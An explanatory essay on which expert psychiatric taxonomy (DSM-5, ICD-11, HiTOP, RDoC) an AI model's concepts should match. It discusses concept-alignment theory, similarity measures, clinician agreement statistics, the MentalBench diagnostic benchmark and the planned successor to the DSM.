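# Which Expert Taxonomy Should an AI Model's Concepts Match When Experts Disagree? The Case of Psychiatric Classification

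## What it means for a model's concepts to match a taxonomy

A taxonomy is a scheme that sorts cases into named groups or places them on named scales. Developers who want to know whether an AI model understands a specialist field often take a taxonomy from the field's experts and count the model's answers as correct when they agree with it. A taxonomy used this way is the model's reference framework. This method works well enough when the experts share a single taxonomy, but psychiatrists have several, and the same answer can be right under one and wrong under another.

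Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) is a useful example because two official manuals define it differently. The DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's manual, uses 20 symptoms in four clusters. The ICD-11, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, uses six symptoms in three clusters. Pettrich, Nesterko and Glaesmer (2025), in *The prevalence of traumatic experiences and PTSD according to DSM-5 and ICD-11*, applied both definitions to questionnaire answers from a representative sample of 2,404 adults in Germany. Each definition picked out 113 people (4.7%), but of those who met at least one definition, only 48.68% met both, or about 74 of 152 people.

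A model that reproduced the DSM-5 result for every person in that sample would miss 39 of the 113 ICD-11 cases and add 39 people who don't meet the ICD-11 criteria. A developer might well not notice, since the model would still agree with the ICD-11 for about 97% of the sample and get the overall prevalence exactly right. The manuals' results differed mainly on the symptoms of re-experiencing the trauma. Earlier studies that Pettrich and colleagues cite point to intrusive memories, which count towards the diagnosis in the DSM-5 but not in the ICD-11. The diagnoses in the sample are probable ones from a questionnaire written for the DSM-5, and clinical interviews might change the numbers.

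In other groups, even the totals differ. *Prevalence and discriminant validity of PTSD and CPTSD in a community sample* reports on 296 young people with refugee backgrounds in Sweden. Under the DSM-5, 24.1% had probable PTSD. Under the ICD-11, the figure was 7.1%, and another 10.8% met the criteria for its separate diagnosis of complex PTSD, which adds lasting difficulties with emotions, self-worth and relationships.

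### The competing frameworks

The Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders (DSM) defines each disorder by a list of criteria, and a person who meets enough of them has the disorder. The current edition is the DSM-5-TR, published in 2022. The American Psychiatric Association is preparing a successor. Its *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (January 2026) presented proposals to include a patient's social and cultural circumstances and to change "Statistical" in the title to "Scientific". By May, Psychiatric News was treating the new name as settled in *Four Sessions Will Focus on the DSM in Progress* (2026).

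The ICD-11 covers all of medicine and includes a chapter on mental disorders. It came into effect in January 2022, and its companion manual for clinicians is WHO's *Clinical descriptions and diagnostic requirements for ICD-11 mental, behavioural and neurodevelopmental disorders*. *Development and innovation in the ICD-11 chapter* explains that the manual's entries set out a disorder's essential features and its boundary with normality. The ICD is explicitly meant for practical use. According to *Proposals for Paraphilic Disorders in the International Classification of Diseases*, the WHO's 194 member states use it to monitor public health and to define their obligations to provide free or subsidised care.

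The DSM-5 and the ICD-11 are both categorical, meaning that a person either has a disorder or does not. Their editors made some effort to make them more similar. *An organization- and category-level comparison of diagnostic requirements for mental disorders* (First, Gaebel and colleagues, 2021) compares 103 disorders that appear in both. It rates 31 as essentially identical, 52 as having minor differences and 20 as having major differences. Another 19 categories appear only in the ICD-11 and seven only in the DSM-5.

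The Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology (HiTOP) is a dimensional model, in which a person has a score on each of several continuous scales. Its builders start from data on which symptoms tend to occur together. *New diagnosis in psychiatry* describes the resulting hierarchy, in which over 100 narrow dimensions, such as insomnia or suspiciousness, combine into larger groupings, then six broad spectra, and finally a general factor common to all psychopathology.

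The US National Institute of Mental Health developed the Research Domain Criteria (RDoC), which serve researchers more than clinicians. *Dimensional phenotype measurement in children with rare genetic conditions* contrasts RDoC with HiTOP. HiTOP uses signs and symptoms, as the manuals do, while RDoC starts from basic psychological and biological functions that cut across disorders.

Most people who talk about mental illness have not read any of the expert taxonomies. A lay concept of mental disorder is what people without clinical training count as a disorder and how they group such problems. Most users rely on lay concepts when they talk to a chatbot.

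A cultural concept of distress is a shared way of experiencing, naming or explaining suffering within a cultural group. Shona speakers in Zimbabwe, for instance, use *kufungisisa*, "thinking too much", both to name distress and to explain it. The DSM-5 lists the term in an appendix, but no DSM-5 disorder corresponds to it exactly.

### Where a taxonomy enters a model

A developer may never decide to use any of these frameworks, but the model will pick up one or more of them anyway, first from its training text. A language model trains by predicting words, and clinical writing (textbooks, case reports, insurance forms) is full of the manuals' categories, while forum posts and novels describe distress in quite different terms. The model presumably absorbs some mixture of these, in proportions that nobody chose. Fluent use of a word is poor evidence of which concept the model has learned. For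 example, *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) mentions an image classifier that had learned to attach the label "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf photographs.

Developers then add labels and rubrics for training and testing. *MentalBench* (2026) tests models on 24,750 synthetic patient cases. The correct answers come from the DSM-5 criteria, in a form that a psychiatrist checked against the manual, so a model can do well only by agreeing with the DSM-5. Some companies write their own standard. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes work with more than 170 mental health experts and reports 65–80% fewer replies that fall short of the company's desired behaviour. The experts helped build what OpenAI calls "taxonomies", which Neowin's *OpenAI says GPT-5 can recognize and respond to mental health crises* describes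 as detailed guides to harmful and ideal responses. These guides sort replies instead of patients, but the same difficulty arises because the 65–80% figure measures agreement with OpenAI's idea of a good reply. A clinician with a different idea cannot tell from it how much the replies improved.

Finally, a prompt can supply the taxonomy. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation*, Kaliosis, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had models estimate PTSD severity from the recorded speech of 1,437 people, then compared the estimates with the people's own scores on a checklist that follows the DSM-5. Asked only for a severity score, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 was off by 11.02 points on average. Adding definitions of the checklist's four subscales reduced the average error to 10.03. The correlation with the checklist rose only from 0.443 to 0.463,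 which could be due to chance. The definitions came from the same checklist used to score the estimates, so the lower error shows a closer match with that checklist.

Wording can matter far more than this. Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, combined 11 open models with various prompts and scoring rules to make 880 automated raters, and applied them all to the same 189 interviews. An instruction to rate only the symptoms a person had explicitly reported lowered the median share of people flagged as depressed by 27 percentage points. Whoever writes that instruction decides, perhaps without noticing, what counts as a symptom.

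### Why concepts come before values

Concept alignment is the degree to which a model sorts and relates things as a chosen group of people does. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) make the most explicit argument for caring about it. What people want depends on how they divide the world into categories, so an observer that misunderstands their concepts will draw wrong conclusions about what they want, however carefully it watches them.

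They work this out for inverse reinforcement learning, a technique in which an observer watches someone act and reasons back to the rewards that person is pursuing. Rewards stand in for values. Let $R$ be the reward function and $\zeta$ the sequence of situations and actions that the observer sees. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(R\mid\zeta)=\frac{P(\zeta\mid R)\,P(R)}{P(\zeta)}.$$

To find $P(\zeta\mid R)$, the observer calculates how probable each action would be if the person were planning well for reward $R$. To plan, the person needs a model of what each action leads to, called the transition function $T$. In the standard method, the observer assumes that the person plans with the true $T$.

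People often plan with something simpler. Rane and colleagues call this simplified picture a construal and write it $\tilde T$. Their proposal is that the observer should infer the reward and the construal together:

$$P(R,\tilde T\mid\zeta)\;\propto\;P(R,\tilde T)\,P(\zeta\mid R,\tilde T).$$

The sign $\propto$ means "is proportional to". The divisor $P(\zeta)$ is the same for every candidate pair, so it drops out of the comparison.

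Their example is Alice, who wants coffee. She much prefers a family bakery to a fast-food outlet, but the bakery is in a closed courtyard that can only be reached through a building, and she doesn't know the building is unlocked. So she goes to the fast-food outlet. An observer who assumes that she knows the city as it really is will conclude that she prefers fast food.

How bad can the mistake get? The paper gives an upper limit on the gap in performance, on the real task, between what an observer learns with the construal and what it learns without:

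$$\text{gap}\;\le\;\frac{\gamma\,|R|^{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\max_{s,a}\big\lVert T(\cdot\mid s,a)-\tilde T(\cdot\mid s,a)\big\rVert_1 .$$

Here $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the weight on future rewards, $|R|^{\max}$ is the largest reward, and the last term is the largest mismatch, over all situations $s$ and actions $a$, between the real consequences of an action and the ones the person has in mind. With $\gamma=0.9$ and a largest reward of 1, the fraction equals 90. A mismatch of 0.1 then allows a gap of up to 9, when the most anyone could earn in total is 10. The bound shows that a small conceptual error can greatly reduce the reward earned, but not how often this happens.

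Rane and colleagues found evidence of this harm in simulations of three small grid mazes, each with a pink goal and a yellow goal. Some blocks in the mazes have passable gaps, called notches, but some walkers mistake a notched block for solid wall. In the hardest case, the walker prefers pink but does not understand notches, so she reaches pink in one maze and settles for yellow in the other two. The standard algorithm assigned the higher reward to yellow with confidence. The algorithm that inferred reward and construal together correctly assigned it to pink, since a walker who preferred yellow would have gone to yellow in all three mazes.

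The researchers then showed the same walks to 100 human participants. Each watched replays and judged two statements true or false: that the walker had realised notches were passable, and that the walker preferred pink to yellow. In three of the four scenarios, 98% or 99% of participants got the preference right. In the hard scenario 70% did, well above chance, so most participants agreed with the joint algorithm.

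Rane and colleagues also report that human judgements of reward correlated at 0.970 with the joint algorithm and at 0.757 with the standard one, but each correlation is based on only four scenarios. The 70% figure is better evidence, though the instructions told participants that walkers might overlook the notches, and one of the two questions was about this. The experiment shows that people can reason about someone else's concepts once the possibility has been raised, but it did not test whether they would think of it unprompted.

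The argument applies fairly easily to psychiatry. Suppose a man has slept badly and lost interest in everything since the spring, but he puts it down to tiredness and doesn't seek treatment. An assistant that assumes he shares the DSM's concept of depression will conclude that he doesn't want treatment, when the option never occurred to him. Rane and colleagues give a similar example of people who don't apply for financial support because they don't know they are eligible.

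### Whose concepts?

Unlike psychiatry, the maze has a true map. Each notch is either passable or not, and Alice's picture of her city is a simplified version of that map. The observer has to work out what her picture is, but never has to choose between it and a rival picture that other competent people defend.

The 2024 paper by Rane and colleagues comes closer to this difficulty. Their standard is the understanding one could expect of "a reasonable human agent", and they want cognitive scientists to find out by experiment what that is. They suppose that when most adults hear the word "apple", they think of a red, sweet one, while many think of a Granny Smith and a few of a yellow variety, and that a model should know this. They grant that people's notions of love and democracy differ even when they share the words, and that an Aristotelian and a Newtonian physicist could not argue productively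 about "motion". Still, they think people can align their values with one another more easily than with a machine, because people already share so much of their picture of the world.

People surely share that picture of apples. But a psychiatrist who follows the ICD-11 and a colleague who follows the DSM-5 are both reasonable human agents with mostly the same training, and they will diagnose PTSD in partly different people. The goal of matching human concepts therefore doesn't determine which concept of PTSD a developer's model should match.

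One response is to settle the matter in conversation. *Alignment Games* (2026) observes that collaborators can mean different things by the same words, and it offers people and AI systems a set of moves for revealing these differences while they work. This suits a user who is present and has the time, but a developer writing a benchmark has to fix the right answers before any conversation begins.

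### Measuring a match

Once a developer has picked a group to match, there is a standard way to measure how near the model comes. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two systems by correlating the distances that each puts between the same pairs of items. Take $n$ items, for example $n$ symptoms. In system $X$, compute the distance $d_X(i,j)$ between every pair, which gives a list of $n(n-1)/2$ numbers. Do the same in system $Y$. Then

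$$\mathrm{RSA}(X,Y)=\rho\Big(\big[d_X(i,j)\big]_{i<j},\;\big[d_Y(i,j)\big]_{i<j}\Big),$$

where $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation, the ordinary correlation coefficient computed on ranks.

Suppose the items are low mood, worry and hearing voices. A model puts low mood and worry closest together, low mood and voices next, and worry and voices furthest apart. A panel of clinicians agrees about the closest pair but reverses the other two. The ranks are 1, 2, 3 for the model and 1, 3, 2 for the panel, so the RSA value is 0.5. A value of 1 means that both order the pairs identically. A value near 0 means that the order in one system doesn't help predict the order in the other, and a negative value means that pairs close together in one tend to be far apart in the other.

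The method is attractive because researchers don't have to say which part of one system corresponds to which part of the other. *Representational geometry* makes this point about brains and computer models, where matching single neurons to single network units is difficult, and it applies equally to a language model and a panel of psychiatrists. The distances between items can come from many kinds of data. For a model, researchers usually compare the lists of numbers that represent each item. For people, they may use a task like the one in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, where participants drag pictures around a screen to place similar things close together. Comparing the ranks of the distances is safer than comparing their raw values because, as *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* argues, there is seldom reason to expect a linear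 relation between the two sets.

The result also depends on the choice of similarity measure and rank coefficient. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) tested two ways of comparing a model's representations. One captured similarity of meaning, while the other also captured association, such as the link between "grief" and "funeral". The rank coefficient matters when distance in a categorical manual depends only on whether two disorders share a chapter. There are then only two possible distances and many ties, which rank coefficients handle differently.

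A measure based only on order also doesn't capture thresholds. Lin gives an example from the rating of individual patients. Two raters, built on the models Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, were almost equally good at ranking people with depression above people without it, but the first would flag 24 out of every 100 people and the second 80. A model could likewise arrange the disorders as a manual does and still draw the line between illness and health in a different place.

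### Reliability, validity and clinical utility

A high RSA value means that a model resembles its reference framework, and whether that is desirable depends on the framework. Suppose a clinic diagnoses depression in anyone who answers yes to the question "Have you cried this week?" Reliability is agreement between raters, or between repeated measurements, of the same case. The diagnosis has high reliability because two nurses who ask the same patient this question will nearly always record the same answer. Validity is the degree to which a category or scale captures a real distinction, shown for example by course, cause or response to treatment. The diagnosis has poor validity because it includes people who cried at a sad film and misses depressed people too numb to cry. It may still have some clinical utility, meaning usefulness for treatment, communication and access to care, if a yes gets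 patients an appointment they would otherwise have waited months for.

Automated raters can be reliable without being valid. In Lin's experiment, the raters' scores for eight symptoms had high internal consistency, with a median Cronbach's alpha of 0.91 (1 is perfect). But the more consistent raters were practically no better at identifying people who had screened positive on a standard depression questionnaire (a correlation of 0.02). Lin points out that a model can score all eight symptoms from one general impression, which makes the scores consistent whether the impression is right or wrong.

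The questionnaire is only another measure, so psychologists ask for more than agreement with it. Kaliosis and colleagues checked their PTSD estimates for convergent validity, or agreement with an established scale of the same thing. They also checked for discriminant validity, here the ability to tell PTSD from depression, anxiety and general distress, and for criterion validity, the ability to predict something outside the scale, such as later spending on mental health care. A benchmark that scores a model against a manual tests only convergent validity. If the manual misplaces a diagnostic boundary, a model that reproduces the boundary exactly will still get full marks.

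Utility and validity can favour different frameworks. HiTOP addresses some well-known criticisms of diagnostic categories, above all that their boundaries are arbitrary. Yet *New Developments in Psychiatric Classification* finds no conclusive evidence so far that using HiTOP in the clinic improves outcomes, and adds that funding systems in much of the world depend on ICD codes. HiTOP's clinical workgroup has built a tool that translates HiTOP's dimensions into those codes. A model that helps a clinic with billing should know the ICD, whichever framework proves more valid.

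## The DSM as an answer key

The DSM-5 determines the correct answer for each of the 24,750 synthetic cases in *MentalBench*. The manual's prose was too dense to mark answers against directly, so the Korean team that built the benchmark rewrote the criteria for 23 disorders as a knowledge graph, a network of items with labelled links between them. The team then generated the cases from the graph.

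### From prose to rules

The graph contains 23 disorders, 84 symptoms, and 23 groups of symptoms, such as the depressive episode. Each disorder or group has its own criteria. For example, a depressive episode requires at least five symptoms, including at least one core symptom (depressed mood or loss of interest), for at least two weeks, with distress or impairment.

Another 87 items are differential diagnoses, or choices between two disorders that can look alike. Each item pairs a situation where the two could be confused with a rule for choosing between them. For example, a patient with depression may also have some manic symptoms, such as racing thoughts. If these amount to a manic episode, or if the patient has had one before, the answer is bipolar I disorder; otherwise, it is major depressive disorder.

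A psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist worked with the team on the graph. They checked that its criteria matched the DSM-5, that the differential rules made clinical sense, and that the everyday forms listed under each symptom belonged there. The graph first listed hopelessness as a form of depressed mood, but they made it a separate symptom because the criteria for persistent depressive disorder list it separately.

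Each case began as a seed, a short list of symptoms with a duration and any other conditions. The team gave every seed five patient profiles, each with an age, an occupation and particular forms of the symptoms (loss of interest might become withdrawal from friends). Each of three language models then wrote up every profile, making 15 cases per seed.

There are four kinds of case. Chart cases are summaries in clinical language that meet all the criteria. Self-report cases are first-person accounts in everyday words that leave out some symptoms. Ambiguous cases fit two disorders and lack the detail that would separate them, so the correct answer is both. Resolved cases include that detail and have one correct answer.

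The two clinicians reviewed the seeds by hand and later rated 220 finished cases for naturalness, diagnostic validity and realism. Their average ratings ranged from 4.36 to 4.94 out of 5. But both clinicians had helped write the rules, and their ratings don't measure whether other psychiatrists, given only the case, would arrive at the intended answer.

### Where the models failed

Each case came with four possible diagnoses. Models had to choose one in the chart and self-report cases and could choose one or more in the others. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the key exactly. The table gives the percentage correct for four of the 22 models.

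| Kind of case | Number of cases | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5-mini | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chart | 1,725 | 94.3 | 94.4 | 71.0 | 89.7 |
| Self-report | 3,450 | 91.2 | 90.4 | 88.5 | 77.8 |
| Ambiguous | 6,525 | 15.0 | 22.5 | 9.0 | 55.4 |
| Resolved | 13,050 | 74.8 | 70.3 | 77.7 | 2.5 |
| All | 24,750 | 62.7 | 62.2 | 60.6 | 33.1 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest total, 62.7%. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better. The totals depend on the mix of cases, since resolved cases make up more than half of the benchmark. If the four kinds of cases counted equally, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would fall from first to fourth, although less than a percentage point would separate the top four.

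Most models did well when they had to name a single disorder from a chart. When the patient's own words replaced the chart, smaller models lost about 11 points and larger ones about 4. Models did worst on pairs of similar disorders. Commercial models usually gave one diagnosis for ambiguous cases, where the key had two, while open models often gave two for resolved cases, where the case had ruled one out. This is why Qwen 3 8B scored highest on ambiguous cases but got almost every resolved case wrong.

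These scores therefore largely reflect how many answers a model tends to give. When the team told the models that a resolved case had exactly one right answer, all of them did well. They could pick the better of two diagnoses, but without that instruction they often gave both. The team considers this a serious weakness because nobody tells a clinician in advance how many diagnoses a patient has.

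That's fair for the resolved cases, but the ambiguous ones are harder to interpret. One seed describes five months of depressed mood, slowed or agitated movement, feelings of worthlessness and thoughts of death, along with some manic symptoms. The answer key lists both major depressive disorder and bipolar I disorder. Nobody can have both at once under the DSM-5, so the pair must mean "either of these". A model that interprets "choose one or more answers" as a request for the most likely diagnosis gets no credit for naming one of them. Committing to a diagnosis too early is a real clinical fault, but a model that only interpreted the instruction differently gets the same score.

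A self-report seed has the same four depressive symptoms and no mania. The DSM-5 requires five symptoms for major depressive disorder, yet the answer key gives that diagnosis. The team had a sensible reason, since patients rarely list every symptom and the other three options (bipolar I disorder and two types of schizoaffective disorder) fit worse. Still, a model that applied the manual strictly would have to reject the official answer. Meeting the full criteria also separates major depression from adjustment disorder, a reaction to a stressful event, and models often confused the two. Some of that confusion may come from the cases themselves, because the team built its ambiguous and resolved cases on similarly incomplete symptom profiles.

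A near-perfect score would mainly show that a model knows the manual and can apply it to a written description. This is a useful skill, and trainee psychiatrists spend years acquiring it. But every case starts from a DSM-5 rule, so the score cannot be used to find mistakes in the manual. The team warns against treating benchmark performance as evidence of clinical reliability.

Testing whether a model recognises illness would require evidence from outside the manual, such as how real patients fared later or which treatments helped them. Even a more modest test against clinicians' diagnoses of real patients would require the clinicians to agree.

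### How often clinicians agree

The American Psychiatric Association measured this agreement before it published the DSM-5 in 2013. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* gives the results from 11 academic centres. Two randomly assigned clinicians interviewed each patient on separate occasions without knowing any previous diagnosis. After their usual interview, they completed a computerised checklist of the criteria.

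The trials measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance. Let $p_o$ be the proportion of patients on whom two clinicians agree, and $p_e$ the proportion on whom they would agree by luck, given how often each makes the diagnosis. Then

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, an editorial on the results, gives an example in which an illness appears in 10% of patients, two colleagues agree 85% of the time, and kappa is 0.46. The numbers work if the first clinician diagnoses 10 patients in 100, and the second agrees about 85% of those 10 and 85% of the other 90. The second clinician then diagnoses 22 patients, 8.5 of the first clinician's and 13.5 others. Chance agreement is $0.10\times0.22+0.90\times0.78=0.724$, so

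$$\kappa=\frac{0.85-0.724}{1-0.724}\approx0.46.$$

Agreement on 85% of patients sounds impressive. But at least one of the clinicians diagnosed the illness in 23.5 patients, and they agreed on only 8.5 of these. (The field trials used a version called the intraclass kappa, which treats the two clinicians as interchangeable. It would give 0.44 here.)

The trials produced usable results for 15 adult diagnoses and eight in children and adolescents. The table shows ten of the adult diagnoses. Where several centres tested a diagnosis, the first figure combines their results.

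| Diagnosis | Kappa | Range across centres |
|---|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder (dementia) | 0.78 | 0.75–0.80 |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | 0.67 | 0.63–0.69 |
| Complex somatic symptom disorder | 0.61 | one centre |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 | 0.27–0.73 |
| Borderline personality disorder | 0.54 | 0.34–0.75 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | 0.39–0.50 |
| Alcohol use disorder | 0.40 | one centre |
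| Major depressive disorder | 0.28 | 0.13–0.42 |
| Antisocial personality disorder | 0.21 | one centre |
| Generalised anxiety disorder | 0.20 | one centre |

A proposed diagnosis of mixed anxiety and depression did even worse, with a kappa of about zero. It was one of three diagnoses in the "unacceptable" range, below 0.20. According to Psychiatric News' *What We Learned From DSM-5 Field Trials*, the association either substantially revised these three or stopped proposing them.

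Clinicians at the Houston centre diagnosed depression in 36% of patients, with a kappa of 0.25. If a proportion $p$ of patients get a diagnosis, the chance that a second clinician confirms the first one's diagnosis is $p+\kappa(1-p)$. For depression this is about 52%. For PTSD, which they diagnosed in 42% of patients with a kappa of 0.69, it is about 82%.

David Kupfer, who chaired the DSM-5 task force, offered two explanations in Psychiatric News (2012) for why depression, one of the most common diagnoses in psychiatry, did so badly. The trials had paid particular attention to new diagnoses that often accompany depression and anxiety. Depression and anxiety can also fluctuate over several weeks, so the second clinician may have seen a patient in a different state. The editorial attributes the poor result more to the criteria, which cover everyone from gravely disabled patients to people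 who would never seek treatment.

The editorial also mentions that when patients rated their own depressive symptoms twice on a scale, the agreement between the two ratings exceeded 0.6. Their depression therefore can't have changed very much between interviews. But even a small change could move someone from five symptoms to four, which reverses a yes-or-no diagnosis and barely alters a score. Much of the disagreement may come from forcing a yes-or-no decision when many patients are close to the cut-off.

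Psychiatrists also disagreed about what counts as a good kappa. Before the results came out, a commentary by Kraemer and colleagues had called 0.4 to 0.6 a realistic goal and 0.2 to 0.4 acceptable. *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability*, a letter whose authors included two people who had conducted the DSM-III field trial, objected that their trial had achieved an overall kappa of 0.66. The DSM-III trial was an easier test, though that does not make 0.28 a good result. It had fewer than six patients with many of the diagnoses and combined these into broad classes, such as anxiety disorders. Two clinicians who diagnosed the same patient with different anxiety disorders would still agree on the class.

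MentalBench reflects none of this. Its 23 disorders include PTSD, depression and generalised anxiety disorder, and its answers are equally definite for all three. If a developer used clinicians' diagnoses as the answer key instead, a model could lose many marks on depression simply for agreeing with a second clinician whose diagnosis differed from the one in the key.

### Many combinations and an arbitrary threshold

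Even perfect agreement between clinicians would not make a diagnosis valid. The validity of depression as a diagnosis also looks doubtful from its written criteria, because people can meet them in so many ways.

The rule in MentalBench's graph makes the number easy to count. There are nine symptoms, two of them core, and a depressive episode needs any five or more with at least one core symptom. Count all the combinations of five or more, then subtract those made up entirely of the seven non-core symptoms:

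$$\sum_{k=5}^{9}\binom{9}{k}-\sum_{k=5}^{7}\binom{7}{k}=256-29=227.$$

Two people with the diagnosis may share only one symptom. One might have depressed mood, poor sleep, weight loss, fatigue and trouble concentrating. The other might have loss of interest, feelings of worthlessness, agitation, thoughts of death and the same trouble concentrating. The real variety is greater than the 227 combinations, since "sleep disturbance" covers both insomnia and sleeping too much. Many of those combinations may be rare, so the count alone doesn't prove that depression is several illnesses. But because the symptoms vary so much, two models can agree on the label while having learned quite different representations of the people it applies to.

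In Psychiatric Times' *The Future DSM* (2026), the psychiatrist Awais Aftab recalls how Robert Spitzer, who led the work on the DSM-III, explained the threshold of five: "4 seemed like not enough and 6 seemed like too much." Aftab argues that the DSM's thresholds don't clearly optimise anything, unlike the threshold for high blood pressure, which doctors set to manage cardiovascular risk. Some of the DSM's thresholds reflect public relations. For example, the twelve-month minimum for prolonged grief disorder was reportedly longer than the research supported, because the people who set it feared a backlash.

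Aftab accepts a best guess as a starting point but objects to research that treats it as a natural boundary. People who build benchmarks can make the same mistake. A model that classifies patients with five symptoms as depressed and patients with four as not depressed has correctly learned the DSM-5's rule, but it has not necessarily learned anything about depression.

### Why psychiatrists keep the categories

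Many critics of the DSM's categories still see a use for them. Aftab calls the manual a "good enough" shared language. A psychiatrist who reads "bipolar I disorder" in a referral letter knows roughly what to expect, and a researcher in another country can recruit similar patients. Both would find it hard to work with a model that used its own categories, however well founded.

The committee planning the next edition offers a second defence: "Clinical decision-making involves categorical choices among a set of finite options." A doctor either prescribes lithium or doesn't. Many of the committee members' colleagues would still prefer continuous scales. The committee's point is a good argument for having cut-offs, but a weaker one for using the same cut-off for every purpose, since a clinic could reasonably set a lower threshold of depression for offering talking therapy than for offering a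 hospital bed.

The most concrete defence of the DSM concerns insurance. *Initial Strategy for the Future of DSM* (Andy, 2026), a post on a patients' forum, quotes at length from a paper in which the committee describes what happened to Rett syndrome. The DSM had listed this condition with autism, but the editors of the DSM-5 removed it once researchers had found its genetic basis. Some American insurers then stopped paying to treat the psychiatric symptoms of people who had it.

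Critics reply that insurers don't need the DSM, since they could rely on ICD codes as they do in the rest of medicine. The committee agrees that American bills carry ICD codes, but says insurers also use the DSM's descriptions and criteria to decide what to reimburse. As long as they do, a model that advises American clinics needs to be able to use the DSM.

The manual also matters in law, though the evidence for this is thinner. In *Future DSM Repeats Past Mistakes* (Psychiatric Times, 2026), Ghaemi and Ruffalo criticize the system for being shaped partly by legal considerations. In their view, the needs of courts and insurers have no bearing on which illnesses exist. They are right, but a model may still have to serve those needs.

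### The planned successor

In its January 2026 roadmap, the committee accepts several of the standard criticisms. As the American Psychiatric Association describes the roadmap, an assessment would have four parts: the patient's circumstances and functioning, biological factors, diagnoses at different levels of detail, and symptoms that cut across diagnoses.

In the committee's example, as Aftab summarises it, a patient has prolonged grief disorder, PTSD with dissociative symptoms, and alcohol use disorder. A clinician would record all three and rate their severity. The clinician would also record the patient's low income, insecure job, history of childhood abuse, irritable bowel syndrome, overactive amygdala on a brain scan, and anxiety not tied to any single diagnosis. When information is limited, the clinician could record a broad category such as "psychosis" without specifying the disorder.

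The biological part would start nearly empty. The committee acknowledges that, outside Alzheimer's disease, no biological marker is yet accurate enough for routine psychiatric diagnosis. It lists candidates, including a blood marker of inflammation that is raised in about 27% of people with depression and may help predict which drugs will work for them.

The manual would become what the committee calls a living document. Michigan Public's *It's the foundation of psychiatric diagnosis* (2026) reports that the manual will be mainly online and that the association has set no strict timetable. The committee expects to issue updates "likely on an annual basis", whereas earlier revisions came about every 15 years. It proposes the name "Diagnostic and Scientific Manual" because the book no longer exists simply to collect hospital and census statistics and the new name keeps the well-known initials.

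Several experts told the committee that the DSM's disorders are not natural kinds, meaning categories that exist whether or not anyone names them, as gold does. Aftab reports that the committee recognises this, but the committee's own wording is more guarded. It calls the concern valid, adds that researchers may not have found the true boundaries yet, and argues that clinicians need something to work with in the meantime. It also worries that doctors, patients and the public treat the current disorders as definitive, and benchmark developers could do the same.

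The committee promises a larger role for people with lived experience of mental illness and wants to involve them as experts, but some who have long argued for this are unimpressed. *The DSM needs more than revision* describes the planned role as "largely consultative", with scientific experts still deciding what counts as evidence. *Why Should People with Lived Experience Be Included in the DSM Revision* proposes a committee made up entirely of people with lived experience, and at least two representatives with relevant experience in every group that reviews a diagnosis. In *Revising the DSM-VI*, leaders with lived experience from eight countries warn that the revision could strengthen a biomedical view of distress and leave its social and political causes unaddressed.

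### Aftab's criticisms

Aftab welcomes much of the roadmap. His most important complaint for anyone building an answer key is that the manual gives every diagnosis the same standing. Readers can't tell from it that schizophrenia has decades of evidence behind it, while disruptive mood dysregulation disorder, a diagnosis for severely irritable children introduced in the DSM-5, has far less. He wants the next edition to indicate how much evidence supports each diagnosis, perhaps by combining how well clinicians agree on it, how stable it is over time and how well it predicts what happens to patients.

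The field trials suggest this would be difficult. Schizophrenia had a kappa of 0.46 and binge eating disorder had 0.56, so a ranking by reliability alone would put schizophrenia below a much newer diagnosis. The editors would have to decide how much weight to give each kind of evidence.

Ghaemi and Ruffalo go further than Aftab. They note that psychiatrists in the 1970s had identified 14 valid diagnoses and that the DSM-III expanded these to 292, and they conclude that the other 278 were invalid. That doesn't follow, since a diagnosis that nobody has validated may still turn out to be valid. But Ruffalo's proposed remedy resembles Aftab's. He would list diagnoses in order of their empirical support, so that clinicians will prefer those with more support.

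Aftab also objects that the four parts leave out psychological factors, such as personality traits or patterns of attachment, although therapists use these to choose and adapt treatment. He calls the omission inexcusable. Another objection is that the DSM defines a disorder partly by "dysfunction", which in practice means that something isn't working as people ordinarily expect, so the technical criteria rest on an everyday judgement. He also finds the committee's idea of dimensions underdeveloped, because adding up symptoms gives a continuous score without showing that the symptoms belong together or that the scale measures something distinct. The rival HiTOP model tries to establish both, and he would like to see it in the manual's appendix.

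The committee does not appear to have answered Aftab directly. In its paper, which came out before his article, it gave a partial answer on validity, saying that it had considered the criticism and found no alternative ready for adoption. That is a reason to keep the present categories for now, but not to present them all as equally well supported. The manual could label the weak ones without adopting a new system.

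### Models trained on the old manual

The DSM is unlikely to change every year. Aftab (2026) points out in *Postpartum Psychosis and Diagnostic Sclerosis* that the American Psychiatric Association has added only one category since 2013, prolonged grief disorder, and that this took enormous effort. Sears (2026) reports in *Is It Time to Rethink Psychiatry's Diagnostic Bible?* that the association was still planning the next edition in October 2026.

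The current test case is postpartum psychosis, a severe illness that begins soon after childbirth. Mirhom (2026) explains in *Should Postpartum Psychosis Be Included in the DSM?* that the DSM-5-TR has no separate diagnosis for it. Clinicians instead diagnose a mood disorder or brief psychotic disorder and note that it began during pregnancy or within four weeks of delivery. Supporters of a separate diagnosis cite a tenfold rise in the risk of a first episode of psychosis or mania, a distinctive course and an excellent response to lithium. The main proposal is to add a new category to the chapter on bipolar disorders.

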